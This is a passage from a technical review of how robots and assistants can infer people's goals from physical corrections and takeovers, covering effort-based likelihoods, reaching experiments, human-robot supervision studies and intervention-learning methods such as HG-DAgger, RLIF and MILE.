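$$P(\text{pushes} \mid \theta) \approx \exp\left(D(\theta) - D^*(\theta)\right)$$

A candidate goal gets a high probability if the person's pushes were nearly the best ones for someone with that goal. A push that was unnecessary for that goal lowers the probability, because someone with the goal could have saved the effort.

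Some invented numbers for the grocery bag show the difference this makes. Let each push take an effort of 1, and let $\alpha = \gamma = 1$. Suppose the person cares only about where the bag ends up. The paths after the two pushes score 5 each, so $D$ is 10 − 2 = 8, but stopping after one push would have scored 9. Now suppose the person also cares about the bag's shape. The first path scores only 3 because it squeezes the bag, and the second scores 5, so $D$ is 8 − 2 = 6. This is the best possible score if no other pair of pushes would have done better.

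Comparing $D$ alone would give an 88% probability that the person doesn't care about the bag's shape. But that candidate falls 1 short of the best possible score, while the candidate who does care about the shape reaches it. Comparing these shortfalls instead gives a 73% probability that the person cares about the bag's shape.

Finding the best possible score is the hard part, because the program has to choose both when to push and how. It samples sets of times at random, optimises the pushes for each set and keeps the best result. This is too slow while somebody is holding the arm, so the robot does it beforehand for each candidate goal and looks up the answers later. The method therefore suits a short list of candidates.

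In the in-person study, nine people corrected two real robot arms carrying a grocery bag, and the robots had to identify the right goal out of three. The sequence method identified it 82% of the time. Using only the final path succeeded 53% of the time, and interpreting each push separately succeeded 31% of the time, about the same as guessing. Another 15 people steered simulated robots through a web browser. With a single robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence, since participants could correct nearly everything. With two robots that had to keep formation, the final path did much worse.

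These results are good evidence that successive corrections should be interpreted together. They are weaker evidence about the effort penalty, because both rival methods also had one in their likelihoods. The researchers also assigned the goals, showed participants the desired path, and told them to minimise their physical effort, so participants had been asked to behave much as the likelihood assumes.

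The effort term also has an odd consequence. Since it adds up squares, two half-sized pushes count as half the effort of one full-sized push. A person with a fixed cost would usually prefer the single push. And until the first push comes, the model has nothing to learn from, however long somebody has been watching the robot in silence. (MILE, a later method for takeovers, also uses the moments when a person does not step in.)

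### Preferences or mistakes

All these methods assume a known account of how people turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour can't justify that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a possible planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

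More observations don't help, because the argument already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann find that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, favours bad explanations when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. One bad explanation is that the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habits. Another is that they value each action they take for its own sake. Both need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation has to separate what the person wants from how anchoring, forgetfulness and hundreds of other biases distort their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a good deal of extra information, though they present that claim as a conjecture.

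Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. A user who corrects a wrong price might want wrong prices and always act against that goal. Nobody would believe this, but the reason for rejecting it has to come from outside the log of corrections.

More plausible alternatives are harder to rule out. Suppose a user thinks the machine has information they don't, and deliberately keeps a fifth of its suggestion. They will move the cup from 2 to 0.4 and from 4 to 0.8, just like a user who wants it at 0 but finds the last stretch too much work. The machine should move the cup the rest of the way to 0 for the second user, but leave it where it is for the first. In the earlier calculation, two corrections seemed enough to identify the goal only because we assumed that the goal doesn't depend on the machine's suggestion.

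Making the correction easier would distinguish these two people. If a better control halved the effort, the person who wants the cup at 0 would move it from 2 to about 0.22, while the other would still stop at 0.4. The theorem still holds, because some stranger planner would also fit the new behaviour. But a designer who is willing to rule out the strangest planners can learn a lot by varying the effort.

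Armstrong and Mindermann themselves give a similar answer, that a learner needs normative assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, which observation alone can't provide. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The effort-limited reading makes one such assumption, that people would accept a better result if it took no effort. That seems safe for somebody pushing a heavy robot arm, but less safe for an author who leaves a clumsy sentence in a draft, because the author might like it.

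Another answer is to collect behaviour from people whose goals are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a model on such cases to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without first specifying how people decide. Experiments on corrections could supply the data, since researchers usually assign the participants' goals. But people may correct more carefully or dutifully when a researcher has assigned the goal than when the goal is their own.

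The harm from a wrong model of the person depends on how the model is wrong. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if the learner only misjudges how random the person's choices are, it recovers the same reward on a different scale. The same analysis covers a person who is slightly mistaken about the task. The learned reward then carries over to new settings about as well as the person's own reward, apart from ordinary estimation error.

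A wrong account of how people decide is more serious. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the inferred reward is then still well defined but may not be the person's actual one. For example, if the robot keeps starting at 2 and at 4 equally often, a learner that ignores effort will become ever more certain that the cup goal is 0.6.

Wang and colleagues, in their paper on timing, tested the standard account against 3,585 corrections from 120 people. They trained one model to predict when people would step in using only the robot's efficiency, as the Boltzmann model would score it. A second model also used six other features of the robot's motion, such as whether it was heading straight for the goal. The larger model consistently predicted corrections better. Dropping either the robot's efficiency or its direction of travel made some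 predictions worse, but dropping its distance from the goal improved them, except when the data included the very latest corrections. Efficiency is part of what prompts people to act, but a likelihood based on efficiency alone leaves something out. Wang and colleagues measured efficiency only by the length of the robot's path, so a richer score might have closed some of the gap between the two models.

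### When the machine lacks the concept

A learner can also have the right account of how people decide and still lack the feature those people care about. Suppose a person turns a cup upright, but the robot represents only the cup's height above the table. The movement is likely to change the height a little, and the robot will learn a preference about height that nobody has. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) showed that tracking uncertainty doesn't prevent this, because the robot spreads its probability over only the goals it can represent, and those probabilities add up to one even if none of the goals is right.

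Their solution uses effort as a test of understanding. The robot compares the person's push, $u$, with the smallest push, $u^*$, that would have produced the same changes in the features it knows about. It then estimates

$$\hat\beta = \frac{d}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

where $d$ is the number of components in the push and $\lambda$ is the price of effort. A low value means that the person did much more work than any known feature required, so they were probably after something else.

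Suppose a push has three components, only the downward one affects height, and $\lambda$ is 1. Someone who pushes down with a force of 3 and sideways with a force of 0.5 wastes very little effort, and $\hat\beta$ is 6. If the sideways force is 4, $\hat\beta$ drops to about 0.09, and the robot learns much less from the push. Bobu and colleagues multiply the usual change in the weights by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the probability that the correction concerned a known feature. They related that probability to $\hat\beta$ using recorded corrections from people they had told what to change.

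In a test with 12 people, the method reduced regret when the robot lacked the relevant feature, meaning that the robot's path was closer to the one participants had been asked to teach. When the robot had the feature, the extra caution made no significant difference to regret. Participants also reported less unintended learning, but not that the robot understood or completed the task any better. This is unsurprising, because a robot that ignores a correction still hasn't learned what the person wanted.

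The sequence method also compares a person's effort with the least that a goal would have required, but it shifts probability to another goal on the list when effort is wasted. If the true goal isn't on the list, the method will still pick the candidate that makes the person look least wasteful.

Wasted effort is an imperfect sign of a missing feature, because people also waste effort when they are clumsy. Bobu and colleagues saw this when they asked 12 people to guide the arm through a whole movement while keeping a cup close to the table. The ideal path by the robot's measure lowered the cup to the table at once and kept it there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seemed more natural, and the robot often couldn't tell from one demonstration what they wanted. With all 12 demonstrations, it identified the right feature.

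The opposite error is harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, but the robot's model did not include distance from the body. Some of the paths people demonstrated also happened to avoid a laptop, which the model did include, so the robot inferred with high confidence that people were protecting the laptop. Its confidence fell once it also had demonstrations from other participants, who took the shortest path past their own bodies and ignored the laptop.

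A richer model of what people might want makes it more common for a correction to fit a goal the person didn't have, because the model offers more ways to explain each correction. Suppose a user deletes the word "guaranteed" from a client report for legal reasons. An assistant that represents only length and tone can explain the edit as a wish for shorter sentences. Deleting the word was also the least work that would have shortened the sentence, so a test based on wasted effort would not detect the mistake.

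## Experiments on people correcting their own movements and a robot's

Laboratory studies can test parts of the effort-limited reading because the experimenter sets the goal and can measure how far each person falls short of it. The most precise evidence comes from reaching experiments, in which people correct their own hand movements within a fraction of a second. Studies of people supervising a robot are closer to the practical problem, but their results are harder to interpret.

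### Correcting a reach when the target moves

Liu and Todorov (2007), in *Evidence for the Flexible Sensorimotor Strategies Predicted by Optimal Feedback Control*, asked seven people to move a pointer 30 cm across a table to a target. The room was dark, so people could see the target but not their moving hand. In three quarters of each person's 240 trials, the target jumped 5 cm at right angles to the reach, either 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds after the hand started moving. People had to stop at the target's new position, and the whole movement had to take between 600 and 800 milliseconds.

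People stopped significantly further short of the target's new position after the latest jumps than after the earlier ones, even though they had enough time to reach it. The late correction lasted about 400 milliseconds, while an accurate 5 cm movement on its own takes a little under 300. Older models, in which the hand follows a planned path or moves as if a spring were pulling it to the target, predict a full correction in every case.

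Liu and Todorov explain the shortfall with a controller that minimises several costs at once:

$$\lVert p^* - p(T)\rVert^2 + w_{\text{stop}}\left(\lVert v(T)\rVert^2 + \lVert s\,a(T)\rVert^2\right) + w_{\text{energy}}\int_0^T \lVert u(t)\rVert^2\,dt$$

Here $p^*$ is the target's position, and $p(T)$, $v(T)$ and $a(T)$ are the hand's position, its velocity and the muscle force at the end of the movement. The constant $s$ puts force on a similar scale to the other terms, and $u$ is the control signal. The first term penalises missing the target, the second penalises failing to come to rest, and the third penalises effort.

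The best controller for this cost responds strongly to position errors early in the movement and more weakly near the end. A strong late correction would make it harder to stop, as a stiff spring overshoots and oscillates. It would also take effort and add signal-dependent noise with little time left to correct it. So the controller leaves some position error uncorrected, and a program that took the correction literally would place the target too close to its position before the jump.

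If the need to stop causes much of the shortfall, removing that need should reduce it. In the model, lowering $w_{\text{stop}}$ from 1 to 0.01 almost eliminated the shortfall. Liu and Todorov tested this with eight people who reached around an obstacle to a bull's-eye mounted on a robot. The robot sometimes moved the bull's-eye 9 cm to the left or right, either 50 or 350 milliseconds into the reach. People had to touch the bull's-eye without pushing it back more than 0.4 cm in one condition, and could hit it as hard as they liked in the other.

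After late jumps, people missed by less and took less time when they were allowed to hit the target. Nobody had told them to hit hard, but their hands were moving two to three times as fast at contact as in the gentle condition. After early jumps, the two conditions did not differ significantly.

In a third experiment, ten people had a visible deadline. The target sank slowly, and they had to reach it before it touched a board. The results were similar, but this time hitting also reduced the error after early jumps. People still overran the deadline in 31% of gentle trials with a late jump, compared with 40% when the deadline was invisible.

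Liu and Todorov had to exclude failed trials from their analysis of these two experiments because the failure signals disrupted the movement. This left 79% of the trials in the second experiment and 58% in the third, so the comparison omits many of the hardest corrections.

### Errors that people had no reason to correct

The sinking target also provided a test of the minimal intervention principle. It had vertical stripes, each 5 cm tall and 1 cm wide, and people had to touch it as close as possible to the white stripe in the centre. Errors to the left or right mattered, but not errors up or down the stripe.

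People's landing points varied about equally in both directions with the earlier bull's-eye, but significantly more vertically with the stripes. People also did not fully adjust to the target's descent. Their landing height varied less relative to the room than relative to the target, the opposite of what close tracking would produce. Because the same people corrected sideways jumps reasonably well, Liu and Todorov conclude that they could have corrected their height but had no need to.

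This is good but indirect evidence for the principle. The target never jumped up or down, so Liu and Todorov inferred the lack of vertical corrections from the spread of landing points in trials without jumps. The stripes were also sinking, while the bull's-eye had stayed at the same height, so some of the extra vertical spread could come from the difficulty of judging a moving target's height. A jump along the stripe would have been a more direct test, because a person following the principle would ignore it.

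Another result shows that people's tolerance for small errors depends on what else they expect to go wrong. In trials where the target stayed still, people's paths varied more during sessions with frequent jumps than during sessions without any. Liu and Todorov found the same pattern in a model they had optimised for an environment with jumps, which corrected jumps better but allowed more variation when none occurred. If supervisors behave similarly, someone watching for serious faults may let small ones pass that they would correct when they expected fewer serious faults, and an observer could not tell this from one uncorrected fault.

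### How much of this is effort?

These experiments show that people trade accuracy against other goals, but they provide weaker evidence that saving effort is one of them. Liu and Todorov acknowledge that their only evidence for an effort penalty was that the model did not fit the data without one. They cite other studies in which people reached more accurately when they tensed opposing muscles. People do not normally do this, which suggests that they care about saving energy as well as being accurate.

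There is also a risk of calling any behaviour optimal after the fact. Participants were told to keep to the time limit but often overran it to get closer to the target. Liu and Todorov treat this as a sensible balance between two costs, but it could also be seen as a failure to follow instructions. The model can fit the overruns by giving lateness a finite penalty, so a good fit does not show that people behaved optimally for the task they were given. The stop-and-hit comparison is more convincing because Liu and Todorov predicted the change before testing it.

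People holding an object with three fingertips correct some deviations that don't affect the grasp, and this earlier finding is harder to reconcile with full optimality. They may care about things the experimenter has not thought of, or they may correct some deviations from habit. Either would be a problem for a program that treats every correction as evidence about the task.

### Estimating costs from movement

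Researchers usually choose a cost function, simulate the best movement for it and compare that with what people do. Inverse optimal control instead infers the costs that would explain recorded movements. *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) presents a version that includes signal-dependent noise.

An experimenter can see the hand but not what the person perceives or the commands sent to the muscles. For each set of candidate costs, the method first computes the best controller and the best way to estimate the hand's position from noisy senses. Then, at each step of the recorded movement, it estimates where the person probably believed their hand was and uses this to calculate the probability of the next recorded position. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole movement,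 and the method looks for the costs that maximize it.

Schultheis and colleagues tested the method on simulated reaches for which they knew the true costs of effort, final velocity and final acceleration. The average error in the estimated costs, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.027, but it rose to 1.766 when the method ignored signal-dependent noise. Adding constant noise of the right average size reduced it only to 0.702. The same problem arises in the cup example, where a program that ignored noise would wrongly attribute unreliable movements to a dislike of effort.

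The model itself generated the data for these tests, so they show that the method works when people behave as the model assumes. The only real reaches that Schultheis and colleagues analysed came from a rhesus monkey. Simulations with the estimated costs looked like the monkey's movements, but nobody knew the monkey's true costs, so the estimates could not be checked against them.

Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025) also fitted costs to human reaches in *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using recordings of two people pointing at a vertical bar from five starting postures. They considered seven possible costs, including energy, joint torque and joint acceleration. In one version, the weight on each cost stayed the same throughout the movement. In others, they split the movement into six or eight phases, each with its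 own weights.

They fitted the weights to ten reaches per posture by one person, then tried to predict that person's other reaches and those of the second person. The table gives the average error in the predicted joint angles, in degrees.

| Reaches predicted | Fixed weights | Six phases | Eight phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those used for fitting | 10.4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Others by the same person | 10.9 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
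| Those by the second person | 11.5 | 7.9 | 8.2 |

Letting the weights change clearly helped, even on new reaches. Using eight phases instead of six improved the fit to the first person but not to the second, so the extra weights may have captured the first person's quirks. The remaining errors are fairly large. With the hand 60 cm from the shoulder, an error of 7 degrees at the shoulder moves the hand by about 7 cm.

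*Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 15 people, found an average error of 9.6 degrees with changing weights and 15.4 degrees with fixed ones. The fixed weights came from an earlier study that used a different fitting method, which may explain some of the improvement. In both studies, the weight on joint acceleration was highest near the beginning and end of the reach.

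Mehrdad and colleagues take the changing weights as a sign that people's priorities shift during a movement. That may be right, but Liu and Todorov's model offers another explanation. Its costs never change, yet its response to position errors weakens as the hand approaches the target, because less time remains and the hand has to stop. Mehrdad and colleagues' model plans each movement without noise or feedback, so it can produce this effect only by changing the weights. The same ambiguity would arise if an assistant's user corrected small faults on Monday but let them pass on Friday, just before a deadline, since the user might have lowered their standards or might have kept them and had less time.

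### A robot that usually failed and one that usually succeeded

In the shape-sorting study, Wang and colleagues varied how competent the robot was. Its planned path led to a correct placement in 75% of trials for half of the 60 participants and in 25% for the other half. Half of the planned failures put the shape in a hole of the wrong colour, and the rest missed the holes altogether.

They also varied legibility, meaning how early an observer can tell where the arm is going. Some participants saw short, direct paths. Others saw legible paths, which exaggerated the movement towards the intended hole, or illegible paths, which started towards holes the robot was not going to use. Each of the six combinations had ten participants, and each participant supervised 64 placements.

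Wang and colleagues told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn a bonus based on the number of successful placements. In fact, the robot followed preset paths, and everyone received the full bonus.

People corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and therefore correct it later. With legible paths, people first corrected the competent robot after 13.6 seconds on average, with 16% of its path remaining, and the incompetent one after 14.8 seconds, with 4% remaining. With direct paths, the averages were 13.5 and 14.3 seconds. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may hold a competent robot to a higher standard.

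The evidence for this difference is weaker than the reported p-values imply. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the statistical tests treated 1,950 corrections as independent, although they came from 60 people, each with their own habits. The averages also include needless corrections, which made up a larger share of the corrections to the competent robot. If people made those corrections early, the competent robot's average would be lower even if people responded to real failures at the same time in both conditions.

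### Which failures did people miss?

Wang and colleagues also report that people missed more of the incompetent robot's failures and gave the competent robot more needless corrections. Their figures for missed failures conflict with each other, however:

| | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct, as reported | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Uncorrected trials that were failures, as reported | 4.1% | 7.1% |
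| The same share, calculated from the first row | about 26% | about 1% |

Each person with the incompetent robot saw 48 planned failures and 16 planned successes. If they missed 11.3% of the failures, they left an average of 5.4 failures uncorrected, along with at most 16 successes. Failures would then make up about a quarter of the uncorrected trials, far more than the reported 4.1%.

The numbers match almost exactly if the labels on the first two rows were swapped by mistake. People would then have missed 4.1% of the incompetent robot's failures and 7.1% of the competent robot's. That would reverse the published finding and support the researchers' original prediction that trust makes people miss failures. The difference would be short-lived, since it was no longer significant once Wang and colleagues excluded each person's first four trials.

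The finding about needless corrections has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues list 1,411 corrections of the incompetent robot and 539 of the competent one. Given the rates of missed failures after the swap, about 30 corrections of the incompetent robot and 93 of the competent one were needless. But the competent robot also had three times as many successes for people to correct by mistake, so people would have needlessly corrected about 6% of successes in both conditions. The claim that people give a competent robot more needless corrections therefore needs checking against the original data before anyone relies on it.

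People corrected most of the failures under either labelling. Participants were likely to notice failures because they had nothing else to do, they expected to be paid for successes, and the colours made many mistakes obvious. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation, by comparison, sent many of the erroneous drafts unedited. An attention rate measured in one of these settings would poorly predict the rate in the other.

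The study also can't show why people left the remaining failures alone, because Wang and colleagues did not record where participants were looking or ask them about individual trials. Some may have missed the mistake, while others may have seen it too late to act.

### Effort and precision

The Yale study is one of the few that measured effort directly. Wang and colleagues calculated effort from the torque people applied to the robot arm during their first correction in each trial. They compared effort with precision, which was how close the arm was to the right position and angle when the person let go.

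More forceful corrections tended to be more precise, and the researchers conclude from this that people trade precision against effort. But the relationship was very weak. The rank correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.18 across the six conditions, where 1 would mean that the two measures ranked the corrections in the same order. With the competent robot, none was above 0.07.

Even a strong correlation between effort and precision would not show that effort limits people's corrections, because careful people could also hold the arm for longer. To test whether effort is the limit, researchers would have to make the same improvement harder or easier and see whether people stop at a different point.

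This task was also unlikely to reveal people stopping short. Once a participant let go, the robot planned a new path to the nearest hole, so the participant gained little by placing the shape perfectly. Placements also either succeeded or failed, so a near miss counted as a failure, whereas a small remaining error in the cup example matters only a little.

### What the moment of correction adds

Two later papers analyse a larger set of recordings from the same set-up, with 120 participants, 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections. In their paper on timing, Wang and colleagues asked whether the moment a person steps in helps identify the hole they want.

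It could help because a person's goal affects how long they let the robot continue. Suppose the robot passes the blue hole and keeps heading for the red one. This gives the person a reason to interrupt if they want the shape in the blue hole, but not if they want it in the red one.

Wang and colleagues trained one model to estimate the goal from the timing alone and another to estimate it from where the person grasped the arm and which way they first moved it. They then combined the two:

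$$P(g \mid t, c) \propto P(t \mid g)^{0.8}\, P(c \mid g)^{0.2}$$

Here $g$ is a possible goal, $t$ is the time of the correction and $c$ is the position and direction of the first movement. The exponents set how much each source counts.

For example, suppose the grasp gives holes A, B and C probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, while the timing gives them 45%, 10% and 45%. Neither source alone identifies the hole, but only A fits both well. Multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one would give A 69%. The weighted formula gives a more cautious 49%.

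The combined model estimated the goal better than either source alone when the data excluded corrections made in the last tenth of the robot's path. When Wang and colleagues included those corrections, the combined model did worse than the grasp alone. That late in the path, people usually grasped the arm close to the hole they wanted, so the grasp already indicated the goal.

Timing also did not help when the program could see where the person released the arm. Most people let go very near the right hole, so the literal reading works well for this task, and timing is useful mainly for a robot meant to start helping before the person has finished. Timing might help more in a task where people stop further from their goal, but we can't tell from these data.

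Most corrections also came late, with only 876 of the 3,585 made in the first 90% of the robot's planned movement. Waiting made sense because the robot might still have turned towards the right hole, and a mistake did no harm until it put the shape down. A person watching a robot carry hot coffee would have less reason to wait, and a program that had learned its timing model from shape sorting could misinterpret an early correction.

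### Learning from the moments before and after

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used those 876 earlier corrections to compare the information on either side of an intervention. The method converts each correction into many small comparisons and learns a value function, $V$, which scores the robot's behaviour at each moment. The probability that a person prefers moment $a$ to moment $b$ is

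$$P(a \succ b) = \Theta\left(\frac{V(a)-V(b)}{0.1}\right)$$

where $\Theta$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two values are equal, the probability is 50%, and if $a$ scores 0.1 higher, it is 84%.

For the period after the intervention, Wang and Fitzgerald treated the correction as a comparison in two ways. The first compared the person's whole corrected path with the rest of the robot's planned path. The second divided both paths into 30 matching points and assumed that the person preferred the corrected path at every point.

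Interpreting the period before the intervention required a guess about what the person was thinking. One version assumed that each moment seemed worse to them than the last, until they stepped in. Another assumed that the robot's behaviour seemed to improve to a peak and then get worse.

In the runs that Wang and Fitzgerald used to choose between models, the 30-point comparison was best at identifying the goal. Its estimates diverged from the target distribution by 0.07 on average (zero is a perfect match), compared with 0.16 for the steadily worsening version and 0.70 for the comparison of whole paths. A single comparison of whole paths probably obscures important differences, since the paths may differ in only a few places that matter.

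The ranking changed when the models forecast how soon a person would step in. The steadily worsening version was off by 0.94 seconds on average, and the 30-point comparison by 1.18 seconds. A model that kept both kinds of information did well on both tasks. It had the best average score for identifying goals, but it was not significantly better than either of the other two.

The models also worked about as well on people whose corrections were not in the training data. This matters because a program that needed hundreds of corrections from each new user would be of little use to most people.

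The forecasting result does not establish that people's opinion of the robot falls steadily before they intervene. A score trained to fall until the moment of intervention roughly tracks the time remaining, so it would help forecast the intervention whatever the person was thinking. Wang and Fitzgerald found that shuffling the scores made most of the forecasts worse. But shuffling also moves the latest score, which would worsen even a forecast that depended only on what the robot was doing at that moment.

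Two further things limit what these models can learn about goals. Wang and Fitzgerald gave them the correct hole during training, so they learned how corrections relate to known goals without having to infer the goals themselves. All 876 trials also contained a correction, so the models could learn when people would intervene, given that they would, but not which faults people would leave uncorrected.

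### Putting a price on correcting

None of the Yale papers tests how the effort or expense of a correction affects the decision to make it. Participants expected a bonus for successful placements and lost no money by correcting the robot. They were standing beside it, and the arm gave way when they pushed. Someone in that position should correct every failure they notice, so the study mostly measured how well people spotted failures and how long they waited to correct them. Telling participants that the robot was learning gave them another reason to step in.

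Liu and Todorov's comparison of stopping and hitting comes closer. People corrected more when hitting, where a late correction didn't make the movement harder to finish. But stopping also required a gentle touch, so the two conditions differed in their goals as well as in the difficulty a late correction added.

A better test would keep the goal and the reward the same and change only the fee or effort required for a correction. The errors would also need to vary in size. For instance, a robot could put a cup down at various distances from a mark, and participants could earn more the closer it ended up. Researchers could then charge a small fee for each correction or make the arm stiffer.

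The control-theory model predicts that a fee would raise the intervention threshold, but people who did step in would remove as much of each fault as before. A stiffer arm would raise the threshold and also make people stop sooner. With the earlier values of $q=4$ and $r=1$, doubling the effort would cut the share of each fault they remove from 80% to 67%. Neither change should affect how far someone moves the cup if they are deliberately keeping part of the robot's suggestion.

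The same experiment could help explain why people leave some faults uncorrected. After each trial, the researcher could offer to fix any faults the participant pointed out, with no further effort from the participant. People would probably mention the faults they had left because of the effort, but not the ones they had missed or didn't mind. Showing them the remaining faults and asking which they wanted fixed would then help separate the faults they had missed from the ones they didn't mind.

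## Tests of robots that learn from takeovers

Every method for learning from takeovers assumes something about what a takeover means. A method may treat the person's actions as worth copying, or it may only treat the robot's last action as a mistake. Researchers usually judge these methods by whether the robot gets better at its task. Many tests use a simulated corrector, a program that stands in for the person, so the results also depend on how closely the program resembles real people.

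### Copying the person's actions

Imitation learning trains a robot to do what a person did in the same situation. If the training data contain only complete demonstrations, a small error can put the robot in a situation the person never encountered, where it is likely to make a larger error. DAgger, a well-known remedy, lets the robot act while an expert supplies the right action for each situation it reaches. The expert then has to steer without being fully in control, which is awkward for a human driver.

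In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) instead let the person take over at will and keep control until handing it back. The robot learned from the person's actions during those takeovers and from some initial demonstrations. In a test on a real car weaving between simulated parked cars, HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road in 5,000 samples of driving. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, while plain imitation had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that these numbers are too small to be strong statistical evidence.

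HG-DAgger does not learn how to drive from when the person chose to step in, or from the moments when they watched and did nothing. But Kelly and colleagues used the timing of takeovers to estimate risk. They recorded how uncertain the robot's neural networks were at each takeover, and used the values from later takeovers to set a limit on uncertainty. In simulation, the robot had one-twelfth as many collisions per metre when it started below this limit as when it started above it.

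*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) describes a method that gives takeovers extra weight in training. The method relies on the observation that people tend to take over when a robot is struggling to enter a bottleneck in the task, and hand back control once it is through.

### Learning from non-intervention

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, also used the periods when the person left the robot alone. They assumed that people let a robot continue while its behaviour is good enough and take over as soon as it isn't. Their method learns a cost $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$, with three rules:

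- $Q(s,a) \le B$ for steps that the person let pass
- $Q(s,a) > B$ for the last steps before a takeover
- $Q(s,a) < Q(s,a')$ when the person chose $a$ over an alternative $a'$

The threshold $B$ was 0 in the experiments. If the robot assigns a cost of 0.3 to a step that the person let pass, training lowers the cost to 0 but no further. Uncorrected steps therefore show where the person's tolerance ends, but not which of two tolerable actions they prefer.

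Spencer and colleagues tested their method on a physical one-tenth-scale car, marking the last 15 steps before each takeover, about 3 metres of driving, as bad. Their method needed 311 samples of human control to learn a right turn without collisions, while HG-DAgger needed 223. But HG-DAgger's steering was much jerkier, at 0.0217 on their measure, compared with 0.0135 for their method and 0.0114 for a human driver. They explain that takeovers are largely abrupt recoveries, so a robot that copies only takeovers gets no examples of the smooth driving in between.

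They also varied how readily a simulated corrector stepped in, and found that an intermediate threshold worked best. When the corrector took over at the slightest fault, the robot used up a lot of the corrector's time and rarely experienced its own mistakes. When the corrector hardly ever took over, the robot had too little to learn from.

The method does not account for why a person chooses not to intervene. Someone who finds takeovers tiring will tolerate worse driving, and the robot will learn that this driving is good enough. The car experiment could not reveal this problem because the researchers asked their driver to intervene as consistently as possible.

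### Treating a takeover as a penalty

People can often see that something is wrong without knowing how to put it right. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that copied this would learn to brake hard, when it should learn to avoid the situation altogether. The method gives the robot a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. The robot then uses reinforcement learning to find behaviour that makes takeovers rare. It gets no other information about whether it is doing the task well.

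Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated correctors whose judgement was separate from their skill. A corrector took over with a probability of about 95% when it judged its own action better than the robot's by more than a margin, $\delta$, and about 5% otherwise. In another condition, it took over at random. The table shows the robots' final scores on three simulated tasks. The pen scores are success rates, and on the other two tasks a score of 100 matches a reference expert's performance.

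| Task | Corrector's own score | RLIF, takeovers after bad actions | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopping | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

Robots far outperformed the weak correctors that supervised them, but this depended on well-timed takeovers. When the corrector with a walking score of 20 used a poor value function to decide when to step in, the robot's score fell from 103 to 34.

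The results for random takeovers are harder to reconcile with the idea behind the method. A random takeover gives no information about the robot's last action, yet a robot trained with random takeovers by a strong corrector got a walking score of 107. One possible reason is that the robot also started with expert demonstrations, all of which had a reward of 0. Only the robot's own actions could be penalised, which may have pushed it towards the expert's behaviour. A high final score alone therefore does not show that the takeovers identified the robot's mistakes.

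Luo and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the robot can fall short of the best possible performance. The corrector's tolerance contributes at most

$$\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

to this shortfall. Here $\epsilon$ measures how often the robot's action differs from the one the corrector would take or regards as best, and $\gamma$ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the present one. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a difference at one step in ten, the limit is $10\delta$. Faults that are each too small to justify a takeover can therefore add up over a long task.

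Random inattention does less harm than always missing the same kind of fault. If a supervisor misses half of all faults at random, the average penalty for a bad step is halved, but bad steps still score worse than good ones. If the supervisor always misses one kind of fault, the robot gets no signal to avoid it.

With a person supplying the takeovers, a real robot arm learned in about 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole, and it succeeded in all 20 test attempts. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate. These results show that human takeovers can be informative enough for RLIF, but they don't show that people decide when to intervene in the same way as the simulated correctors.

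### Giving interventions a cost

MILE comes closest to the effort-limited reading. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, assume that people compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and step in if the difference is large enough. The probability of a takeover is

$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s, a) = \Phi\left(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a')] - c\right)$$

where $a$ is the action the person would take, $a'$ is the action they expect from the robot, and $Q$ is now a value, so higher is better. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $c$ is the cost of intervening. If the person's action is better by 2 and $c$ is 1, they take over with a probability of 84%. If $c$ is 3, the probability falls to 16%.

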